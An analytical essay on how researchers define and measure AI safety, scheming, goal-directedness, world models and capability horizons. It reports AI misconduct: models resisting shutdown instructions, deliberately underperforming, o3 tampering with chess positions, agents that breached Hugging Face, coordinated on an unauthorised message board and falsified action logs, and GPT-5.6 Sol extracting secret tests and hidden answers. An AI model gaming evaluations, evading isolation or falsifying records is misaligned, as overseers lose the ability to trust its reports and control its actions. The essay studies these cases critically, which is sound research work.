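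Harding and Kirk-Giannini find a similar ambiguity in "AI safety", which they treat as a problem in conceptual engineering. Many researchers would say that the field includes all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, but in practice they often act as if it included only work on catastrophes caused by future systems. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude Bostrom's work and most other theoretical arguments about advanced AI.

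Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge these definitions by whether they explain why the standard examples of AI safety research belong to one field, and whether using them would help reduce harm. They conclude that the broad definition does both best. It includes research on bias, privacy and misinformation, but still excludes some ethical questions about AI, such as whether a company's power over its users is legitimate.

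Adopting this definition could change decisions, because the boundaries of a field influence who gets money and whom politicians consult, but it wouldn't change anyone's prediction about what an AI system will do. Someone who thinks human extinction is by far the greatest danger might object that a broad label will draw money away from preventing it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge each project on its merits. That is sensible, but the label doesn't provide a way to compare a small chance of extinction with a widespread harm happening now.

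The field can have a broad name while its aims have narrower ones. The two papers' proposals for organising research do conflict. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers who study social harms to work more closely with those who study catastrophic harms. Jha and colleagues want conferences to give the different kinds of alignment research separate reviewers, partly because a 2025 study found that the ethics and safety communities mostly cite their own members. Jha and colleagues take this as a sign of separate expertise, but it could equally be a sign that the two groups don't read each other's work enough.

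### Inferring "scheming" from behaviour

AI researchers use "scheming" for the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that the experiments published by then were too weak to show whether AI systems do this. They distinguish a *capability*, what a system is able to do, from a *propensity*, what it tends to do. A model that deceives people when told to has shown only the capability.

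Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare these experiments with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned to use 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". This looked like a new compound word, though she may have signed "water" and then "bird". Herb Terrace, who began as an enthusiast, recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeating a demand for an orange. Terrace's results led funders to withdraw from the field.

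The ape researchers had no estimate of how often impressive combinations would turn up by chance. Summerfield and colleagues find the same gap in several AI studies. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it gave more wrong answers than when they told it to answer correctly. They presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities from evaluators, but it may show only that models follow instructions. In another, o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74 per cent of its chess games against a strong program. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this is cheating, but the researchers also defined unexpected moves as hacks, and those could just be poor moves.

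A better control would show whether a frightening story changes how a model behaves. Some experimenters tell a model to finish a set of problems and also to shut itself down, and sometimes it keeps working. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing this with a harmless conflict, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert while saying that another is better. If the model ignored the shutdown instruction in 20 of 100 runs and the dessert instruction in 18 of 100, it probably just handles conflicting instructions badly, and the developer should make them clearer. If it ignored the dessert instruction in only 2, something about being shut down made a difference, and the developer should examine the model much more closely before releasing it.

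People who test models for dangerous behaviour can reasonably reply that they often only want to refute a claim such as "this model never blackmails anyone", which takes only one clear case. But one case doesn't show how often the model would do it outside the test. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a paper on finding such incidents in real use, concedes that many experiments may show capability rather than propensity, but still treats them as signs of concerning behaviour that could become catastrophic as more capable models come into wider use.

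Animal research also shows that people can be too cautious about attributing complex cognition. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* recalls that, for much of the twentieth century, researchers avoided explaining animal behaviour by beliefs or intentions, partly because they feared anthropomorphism. Later work revealed complex cognition in crows, parrots, octopuses and honey bees. Always preferring the simpler explanation will sometimes be wrong, and underestimating a dangerous AI system could do more harm than overestimating it.

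Summerfield and colleagues are less convincing when they compare a model to an actor. They think a model's conduct in a fictional scenario is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, just as an actor who plays a gangster may be gentle offstage. But an actor knows where the stage ends and carries a prop gun, whereas a model with access to real computers can do the same damage whether or not it is playing a part. To prevent that damage, developers need to know which situations lead the model to take on a harmful role.

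Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they think the danger may be real. Mistaking capability for propensity is one of the more important confusions, because it affects both how often people expect a model to misbehave and what they do to stop it.

### What "motivated" the agents at Hugging Face?

The OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on hacking tasks. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they had found a way to cooperate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the program that scored the tasks, rather than to steal answers.

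On a literal reading, the agents had an internal state that represented knowing how the scorer worked as a goal, and that state caused the attack. This is roughly Davidson's account of human action. On a predictive reading, the sentence means only that we can predict what the agents did by assuming they wanted to know how the scorer worked.

METR's main evidence comes from the reasoning that the agents wrote down. An AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour and tagged each with one or more reasons for joining:

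| Apparent reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI system that read the transcripts classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or earlier records for about 30 per cent. METR warns that these two motives are often hard to tell apart and that its staff had no time to check the tags carefully. The staff also noticed that the AI system tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

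Models' written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to what causes their behaviour. In one experiment described by Summerfield and colleagues, a hint about the right answer often made models change their answers, but the models mentioned the hint only 20 to 30 per cent of the time. METR's evidence therefore supports the predictive reading much better than the literal one.

To predict an agent's behavior well, one has to assume the right beliefs and the right goal. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They found another way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had done it. Someone who assumed that agents do whatever earns the score would have expected them to hand in the answers and stop.

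A commenter on the blog Planned Obsolescence, where one of the investigators wrote about the incident, suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. This explains much of the cheating, but not why some agents gave up their own chance of success to get information for the others. To predict that, one has to assume that they also wanted to help the group.

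If calling an agent "motivated" is only a way to predict its behaviour, developers would prevent harm by changing the situation until the same assumptions predict harmless behaviour. They could isolate the agents properly, cut off their internet access and remove the impossible tasks, which make up an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the test. They could do all this without knowing what goes on inside the model. But the prediction is based on one kind of situation and may fail in another.

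If the agents literally had such goals, those goals could reappear in quite different work. Developers would then have to find and change the training that produced them, and check the model's internal activity and its behaviour on new tasks. Clearer instructions would probably not have helped on either reading, because the agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and nearly all of those active at the time joined in anyway.

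Some evidence suggests that the tendency was stable. The agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had wiped an earlier board on 6 July, and agents in new runs were communicating in the same way two days later. Researchers also told METR that these models had been setting up such boards since at least May. But the new runs used similar tools, so this doesn't show whether the model or its circumstances caused the behaviour. To find out, researchers could give the same model only tasks it can solve, and give the impossible tasks to a model with different training.

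Many agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but not their written reasoning, although a scorer that read the full transcript would have seen both. This fits Turner's account of reward. METR suggests that the agents might have left their reasoning alone because OpenAI tries not to train on it, so they may never have learned to falsify it. If so, their past rewards explain this behaviour better than any calculation about the scorer they faced.

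METR could not check this, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded investigating how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. Better isolation is worth having on either reading, but if the attacks stop once the agents are properly isolated, that won't show that the model itself has changed.

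## What has formalising agency and goals achieved?

METR called the agents at Hugging Face "motivated" without an exact account of what it takes for a program to have a goal. For well over a decade, some AI researchers have tried to develop a mathematical one. We can judge their work by what people can now prove, measure or build that they couldn't before.

### MIRI's case for deconfusion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the most ambitious case for this work in 2018, when Nate Soares, then its executive director, used infinity as an example. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, such as what happens if you subtract it from both sides of an equation. A student who has learned Georg Cantor's concepts avoids these mistakes without being cleverer than they were. Once one person has cleared up a confusion, everyone else can learn the result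 easily. Soares thought this had already happened once in debates about AI, since a teenager who read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* could now avoid the repetitive arguments of the late 1990s.

Cantor defined two collections as the same size if their members can be paired off one to one. He then used this definition to prove, among other things, that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Mathematicians kept the definition because it led to valuable theorems.

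Two MIRI researchers, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, set out the main confusions about agency in "Embedded Agency", an illustrated series from the same year. Hutter's AIXI stands outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. A real agent is a small part of the world it acts on, which raises four problems:

- how to compare possible actions when the agent can reason about which one it will take
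- how to model a world that is bigger than the agent and contains it
- how to build a more capable successor that keeps the agent's aims
- how to stop parts of the agent from working against the whole

One example is an agent that must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. It looks for proofs of what it would get from each choice, then takes the one with the higher proven payoff. Suppose it finds a proof that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. It therefore takes the $5. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the absurd statement is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and nothing exposes the mistake. Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, implies that some agents of this design would find such a proof. The example shows that working out the consequences of each option and taking the best is not a complete method for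 choosing.

MIRI's best-known positive result concerns the puzzle about the trillionth digit of pi. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. They treated the probabilities as prices in a betting market and proved that no efficient trading strategy could make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited sum. This gives an exact sense in which "one in ten" can be a reasonable answer. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and nobody has aligned an AI system with it.

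MIRI moved away from this kind of research. In 2020 it announced that the research directions it had started in 2017, most of them unpublished, had largely failed. By early 2024, its leaders thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time, and they put policy and public communication ahead of it. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. This counts against the hope that deconfusion would lead to a safe design before somebody built a dangerous one. It is weaker evidence on whether the questions have answers, because the pace of AI development also influenced MIRI's decision, and outsiders can't assess work that it never published.

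### Shimi's attempt to define goal-directedness

Adam Shimi, who defended outcome-based definitions against Ngo, tried to clarify a single concept, goal-directedness. In early 2021 he, Campolo and Collman reviewed the literature on it and turned the common intuitions into tests for any future definition. The tests concerned what may count as a goal, how well a goal explains a system's behaviour, whether the system still pursues the goal in new circumstances, how far ahead it looks, and how goal-directedness relates to competence.

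The first of these tests is meant to exclude cases like the rock whose goal is to roll downhill. In 2018, Rohin Shah gave the example of a robot that only twitches, and so perfectly maximises a score for twitching.

Shimi at first thought that researchers should start from such intuitions rather than from what they want to use the concept for. Arguments about AI risk rely on the intuitions anyway, he reasoned, so working backwards from the arguments would only lead to the same place. He retracted this in *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, where he wrote that ignoring applications had sent him off on tangents with no way of checking whether they were relevant. He then turned four uses of the concept into requirements:

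| Use | What a definition must do |
|---|---|
| Predicting subgoals such as self-preservation | Cover every system that could have them |
| Replacing the assumption that AI acts optimally | Cover competent systems such as AlphaGo, which is not strictly optimal, but not all systems |
| Explaining the danger of networks that learn their own goals in training | Cover only systems to which the arguments about that danger apply |
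| Assessing systems that do what an overseer would approve of | Rate them as less goal-directed than systems that maximise one quantity |

These requirements are more useful than the intuitions because a definition can clearly fail them. They are also hard to meet together, since the requirement about subgoals calls for a broad concept and the one about learned goals calls for a narrow one. Showing that no definition can meet both would be useful, because it would mean that people who argue about AI risk are using one name for at least two concepts.

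Defining goal-directedness also risks circularity. If "goal-directed" meant "liable to resist being switched off", it would be trivially true that goal-directed systems are liable to resist, and we would still have to find out which systems are goal-directed. Shimi partly avoids this by requiring only that goal-directedness be necessary for subgoals such as resisting shutdown.

In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi described his earlier writing as confused and confusing. He had defended a purely behavioural definition of goal-directedness, and readers could have taken him to deny that systems have inner states worth studying. He meant that people care about goal-directedness because of the range of behaviour it leads to, so they need to understand that range. He thought they would probably still have to look inside a particular system to check whether it is goal-directed. He acknowledged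 that he could be wrong, mainly because nobody may be able to formalise the range.

A commenter raised the hardest case, a system that temporarily stops pursuing its goal in order to deceive people. Shimi answered that the system must eventually pursue its goal to achieve it, but he was not sure that anyone could detect the deception before then. Neither essay contains a definition. The project's main results were a set of requirements and a frank account of how someone can become confused while trying to clarify a concept.

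### Agents, devices and causal experiments

Others have written definitions exact enough to calculate with. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's stances into competing hypotheses. Suppose a dot moves around a grid. A "device" description gives a rule that maps the dot's inputs to its movements, such as turning left at every wall, while an "agent" description gives a function that the dot optimises, such as closeness to one corner. Each description assigns a probability to the observed path, and Bayes' rule uses these probabilities to compare the two kinds of description. If the two kinds start out equally likely, and the path has a probability of 0.09 under the agent descriptions and 0.01 under the device descriptions, the probability that the dot is an agent is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01), or 90 per cent.

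This method also gives more weight to simple goals, much as Legg and Hutter's formula gives more weight to simple environments. That should keep the twitching robot from counting as an agent, because the goal of twitching is no simpler than the rule "twitch". But two people who start with different weights can watch the same dot and disagree about whether it is an agent, which is why the paper's subtitle includes the word "relative".

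*Discovering Agents* (2022) uses experiments instead of observation to identify agents. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose a mouse turns left to reach some cheese. Experimenters then swap the passages so that turning left leads away from the cheese, and let the mouse learn this. If the mouse now turns right, its policy depended on what turning left would achieve, whereas a ball that rolled left before the swap would still roll left after it.

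The thermostat that someone wired to a cooler by mistake fails this test, but an engineer who knew about the cooler beforehand would have built the thermostat differently. Similarly, a network will usually learn a different policy if experimenters change the effects of its actions before training, but it may carry on as before if they make the change after training has ended. Whether a system counts as an agent can therefore depend on when experimenters make the change and what they allow to adapt, so they must specify both when they apply the definition.

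The paper gives procedures for turning the results of such experiments into a diagram of decisions and goals, and proves them correct under its assumptions. Unlike a dictionary definition of "agent", the procedures show an investigator which experiments to run. However, they give only a yes or no, and researchers must first label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them.

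### Giving a mouse a score

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes or no with a number. They follow Dennett in holding that a system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming a goal helps us predict it. Take a mouse that sees cheese on one side and can move towards it or away from it. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Write the suspected goal as a utility function, here +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
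2. For each level of success, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. In this example, the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^(−β)), where a larger β means that the goal has more influence on the choice.
3. Choose the β that best predicts what the mouse does.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the mouse's actual moves, and subtract what random guessing would get, which is ln(1/2).

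If the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability p, the best prediction is also p, and the score is:

p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2

For a mouse that picks the better move 90 per cent of the time, this is 0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303) + 0.693, or about 0.37 nats. A *nat* is a unit of information based on natural logarithms.

| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Score in nats |
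|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

In the last row, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always takes it, because perfect avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues say that anyone who dislikes this can give worse-than-random behaviour a negative score. A mouse that makes ten such choices can score up to 6.9 nats, so scores from tasks of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

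The number is called *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, entropy being a measure of randomness. Doubling all the utilities does not change it, and it is zero for any goal that the system can't affect. The definition also led to a non-obvious theorem. If a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, it must score at least as high for the step as for the outcome, provided that every way of valuing the step counts as a possible goal. An AI with plans for next week must therefore also look goal-directed about the state of the world tomorrow, so investigators needn't wait a week for evidence. Carnap would have counted the theorem as a sign that the concept is fruitful.

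MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on a small grid with a cliff, a goal square and a wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. A perfect agent's score also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to four, because accidental success was now easier. The score stayed higher when they searched for the goal that best explained the agent's behaviour, because the agent was heading for the nearest goal squares, and a goal that rewarded only those explained its path better than the real one did.

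The measure has serious weaknesses for larger systems. Researchers have to be able to run different policies in the environment, and the calculation may be intractable when there are many variables. The score also depends heavily on which variables researchers choose. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be uninformative. If researchers leave out the variables that a system's actual goal concerns, its score will be misleadingly low.

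### Objections from the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They first remove the cheese, so that a mouse searching for it does no better than one wandering at random, and every strategy is equally good. They infer that the definition is too permissive, because it makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But the formula gives both mice a score of zero, as they acknowledge in a footnote, so it seems too strict instead, because it misses a mouse that is looking for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that the score measures the evidence for a goal, and that a lack of evidence doesn't show that there is no goal.

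In another case, the mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes. If the model records only whether the mouse ends up in the hole, the score is zero. If it also records which side the mouse fell in from, a mouse that always goes left will look as if it wants to fall in from the left. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on how we describe the situation.

Their best objection is about how finely to specify a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Every goal has a slightly more detailed version, and the two can lead to identical behaviour in every test so far. An experimenter can tell any particular pair apart, for instance by offering the mouse a different food, but there will always be more pairs to test.

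Many purposes don't require a complete account of a system's goals. A developer who wants to know whether a coding model aims to write correct code or merely to pass the tests can give it tasks where the tests are wrong. This may settle the distinction the developer has to act on, though it leaves many finer ones open.

The standard calculation doesn't work when two mice watch each other, because each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which creates a loop in the diagram of causes. Game theory offers ways to handle this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits the measurement of groups of agents such as those at Hugging Face, but it doesn't show that their goals are a matter of opinion.

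Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a second program to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, and they infer that networks don't encode goals directly. The experiment is weak evidence for that because the tasks involved sorting points into two groups, which hardly counts as pursuing a goal. The program was also given only raw weights, whereas the probes that worked on Othello-GPT used the network's activity as it ran.

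Formal definitions of goals help researchers interpret an experiment on mice. Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues found brain cells that tracked the animal's progress through a task rather than what it was trying to reach. A search for a stored picture of the goal could therefore fail in an animal that does pursue goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe AI systems in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence. They also say they are "amenable" to treating the existing measures as useful tools whose assumptions people should state. This is close to what MacDermott and colleagues claim, since their measure, inspired by Dennett, was only meant to quantify how well a goal predicts behaviour. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the result counts as a measurement of the system. It could count as one even though it depends on a frame of reference, as speed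 does.

### Do language models do their best?

The mouse's score mixes up how hard a system tries with how able it is. Shimi had suspected that goal-directedness has more to do with really trying to reach a goal than with reaching it, and suggested studying average chess players, who want to win but often don't. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, formalise something very like this. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities for a given goal:

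(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its capabilities − random result)

On one measure of goal-directedness, a mouse with a poor sense of smell that finds the cheese 60 per cent of the time, the best it can do, scores (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.6 − 0.5) = 1. A mouse with a perfect sense of smell that finds the cheese only 90 per cent of the time scores (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. On MacDermott's measure, the first mouse gets 0.02 nats and the second 0.37, so the two definitions rank the mice in opposite orders. Both definitions are exact, but people who use "goal-directedness" for both could easily end up in a verbal dispute.

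To find out what a model is capable of, Everitt and colleagues tested it on parts of a task separately. In a simulated world of three to five blocks, one task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about 10 per cent. In a separate test, it only had to estimate one block's height. The researchers used its errors in that test to simulate how tall a tower it would build if it measured just as carefully. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 17 cm and the model's actual towers 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness would be (16.2 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.6.

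In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and then build them, while the program randomly changed a fifth of the model's actions and sometimes inserted a Wikipedia passage as a distraction. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They left out models trained to reason at length because these kept inventing the environment's replies.

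Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may not have fallen short at all. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

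The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in a similar order when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently the models rebuilt a falling tower. This suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable trait, at least in tasks with blocks, but it is harder to say what that trait is. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring may be pursuing brevity very effectively. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt, which limits its use for anyone worried about other goals.

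All eight models are now old, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were persistent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also tries to distinguish poor ability from a weak goal. It first tests an agent's abilities and then alters its surroundings. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally hard, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. A single score could hide this weakness, which a user would want to know about.

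### A theorem about world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned an internal model of the world, whether or not its designers gave it one. The result bears on an old dispute about whether intelligent agents need such a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that they don't, because the world is its own best model.

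They assume a world with a finite number of states, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the state fully, has at least two possible actions and never chooses at random. The chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and these chances never change. A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between such sequences, and its *depth* is the number of steps. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ is 0 for a perfect agent.

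Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Someone who knows only what the agent would do for each goal can then calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for a depth of 101 and 0.007 for a depth of 10,001. Even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as it could, the error at a depth of 10,001 is at most about 0.02.

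The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's attempts to turn a stiff door handle succeed 70 per cent of the time. We give it the goal of trying ten times and succeeding either at most r times or more than r times, and it must commit to one of these options with its first action. If r is 6, the chance of succeeding more than six times is 65 per cent, so a perfect agent chooses "more than r". If r is 7, the chance of succeeding at most seven times is 62 per cent, so it switches to "at most r". An observer who sees only this switch can work out that the handle turns between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. Longer series of attempts narrow the range.

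The theorem does not apply to an agent whose goals concern only its next step. To open the door right now, a robot needs to know that pushing works better than pulling, but not how often pushing works. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

They also tested a version of the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption about competence, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. They hope people will one day extract a capable AI's world model, which would be far larger than 20 states, and use it to check the AI's plans.

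*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. An agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough. We can let the robot choose between turning the handle r times in a row and failing once. It prefers three successes (a 34 per cent chance) to one failure (30 per cent), but prefers one failure to four successes (24 per cent). These preferences put the probability of success on a single attempt between about 0.68 and 0.72.

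The theorem holds even for an agent that can't see anything. The goals are about the true state of the world, so the agent can reach one without knowing that it has. To do well, it must bet correctly at the start and can then move mostly at random. If the goals were about what the agent observes, it would not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes also thinks that penalising slowness might make the theorem false.

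Much of the result in this case comes from the choice of goals, since an agent that reliably bets correctly on how often a handle will turn must have information about how often it turns. The theorem is still useful because it specifies how accurate that information must be and how to extract it, but it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. Van Duijn and colleagues' strong sense of "world model" requires the model to help cause behaviour, so a dispute about world models in that sense is still open.

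*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites a 2025 proof of this result as showing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents, and trains language models to simulate the environments in which agents work. That may well be a good idea, but the theorem alone gives no reason to build a world model separately if every sufficiently general agent ends up with one anyway.

An older theorem helps show whether this success owes more to a definition or to a theory. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed to prove that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. As Richens and colleagues point out, they actually proved that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator doesn't act at random. Conant and Ashby counted the regulator's policy as a model, even though the policy could be to do the same thing in every situation. Richens and colleagues require a world model to predict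 what each action will lead to, within a stated error. Without that clearer definition, they could have proved something equally uninformative.

But Richens and colleagues did not have to settle what an agent or a goal is. They say their definition of goal-directed behaviour is not complete, and they chose a minimal one that fits the mathematics of Markov processes and a logic of time from the 1970s. Most of the proof comes from those theories rather than from the definition of "agent". The theorem may also make it unnecessary to include world models in such definitions. Several theories in psychology and neuroscience assume that agents have world models, but Richens and colleagues suggest assuming only a measurable level of competence and deriving the world model from that.

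## What happens when a test, a forecast or a contract needs a definition?

Richens and colleagues could choose whichever definition of an agent suited their proof. People who run a test, ask for a forecast or sign a contract need a definition that someone else can apply to a particular system at a given time. They usually get one by replacing the disputed word with a procedure. People who disagree about what "intelligent" means can then agree on a result, and a forecast can be shown to be wrong. But the result may have little to do with their original disagreement, and someone still has to interpret words in the procedure, such as "task" or "success".

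### Measuring ability in hours

In 2023 Ngo suggested defining AGI relative to a length of time. A system is a *t-AGI* if, on most cognitive tasks, it does better than most human experts who are given time t. A one-minute AGI could answer questions about a short passage, a one-hour AGI could sit an exam, and a one-month AGI could carry out a plan such as founding a start-up. People who wouldn't call a chatbot "AGI" might still agree that it is a one-minute AGI. But Ngo didn't list the tasks, so nobody can simply look up a system's t.

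METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures something narrower, a model's *50% time horizon*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR has the model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the results, which we can write as:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

P is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time a skilled person needs for it, and s sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which P is one half. If h is 4 hours and s is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks. These are human hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, and the model may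 run for a much shorter time.

A four-hour horizon isn't enough to make a model a four-hour AGI, because METR's tasks are self-contained software tasks, whereas most jobs that last a month involve other people. The horizon also requires the model to complete only half the tasks, which is a low standard for many purposes. On the same curve, the model would complete 99 per cent of tasks only if they took a person less than two and a half minutes. METR would find that figure very hard to check, because even a perfect model would fall short of 99 per cent if faulty scoring rejected correct answers on 2 per cent of the tasks.

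The horizon also depends on the set of tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed some tasks, mostly because the description was confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily exploit a loophole. These revisions somewhat changed the estimates for the 14 models it reassessed. A month later, METR (2026) called the new set "nearly saturated", so measuring stronger models will require longer tasks.

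### When is a task complete?

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests that METR would use to score it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate depends on how it counts such attempts:

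| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A toy example shows why the treatment of cheating can matter so much. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It cheats in 40, and of the other 60 it succeeds in 30 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if METR discards the attempts with cheating. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 per cent, so it is shorter than these tasks if cheating counts as failure and longer if it counts as success.

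METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task disallows. This avoids the question of whether the model meant to cheat, but someone still has to decide what the task allows. For example, a programmer who finds working code on a company's server and reuses it might be doing the job well. METR also thinks the exact wording of its instructions affects how often models cheat.

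A customer who wants work done to a specification has good reason to count cheating as failure. That may be too strict for someone who wants to know what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success is much worse for this purpose, because finding a flaw in METR's scoring shows little about whether the model could do several weeks of programming.

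METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. From the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, it concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve the text before publication, though METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.

People also use time horizons to predict when AGI will arrive. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year. It says this suggests AGI within about three years, although it expects growth to slow. Suppose growth stayed at tenfold a year and "AGI" meant a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. AI would then reach AGI in 27 months from a horizon of 11.3 hours, but in only 10 months from 270 hours. If "AGI" meant a horizon of one working month, it would take 14 months from 11.3 hours. So how cheating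 is treated moves the date by more than a year, about as much as the choice between these two definitions of AGI.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is the latest in a series of tests based on Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. It puts a system into a simple turn-based game without explaining the rules or the goal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

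When the test came out in March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained the scoring. The score for each level of a game is (human actions ÷ AI actions)², capped at 1. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human therefore scores 0.25.

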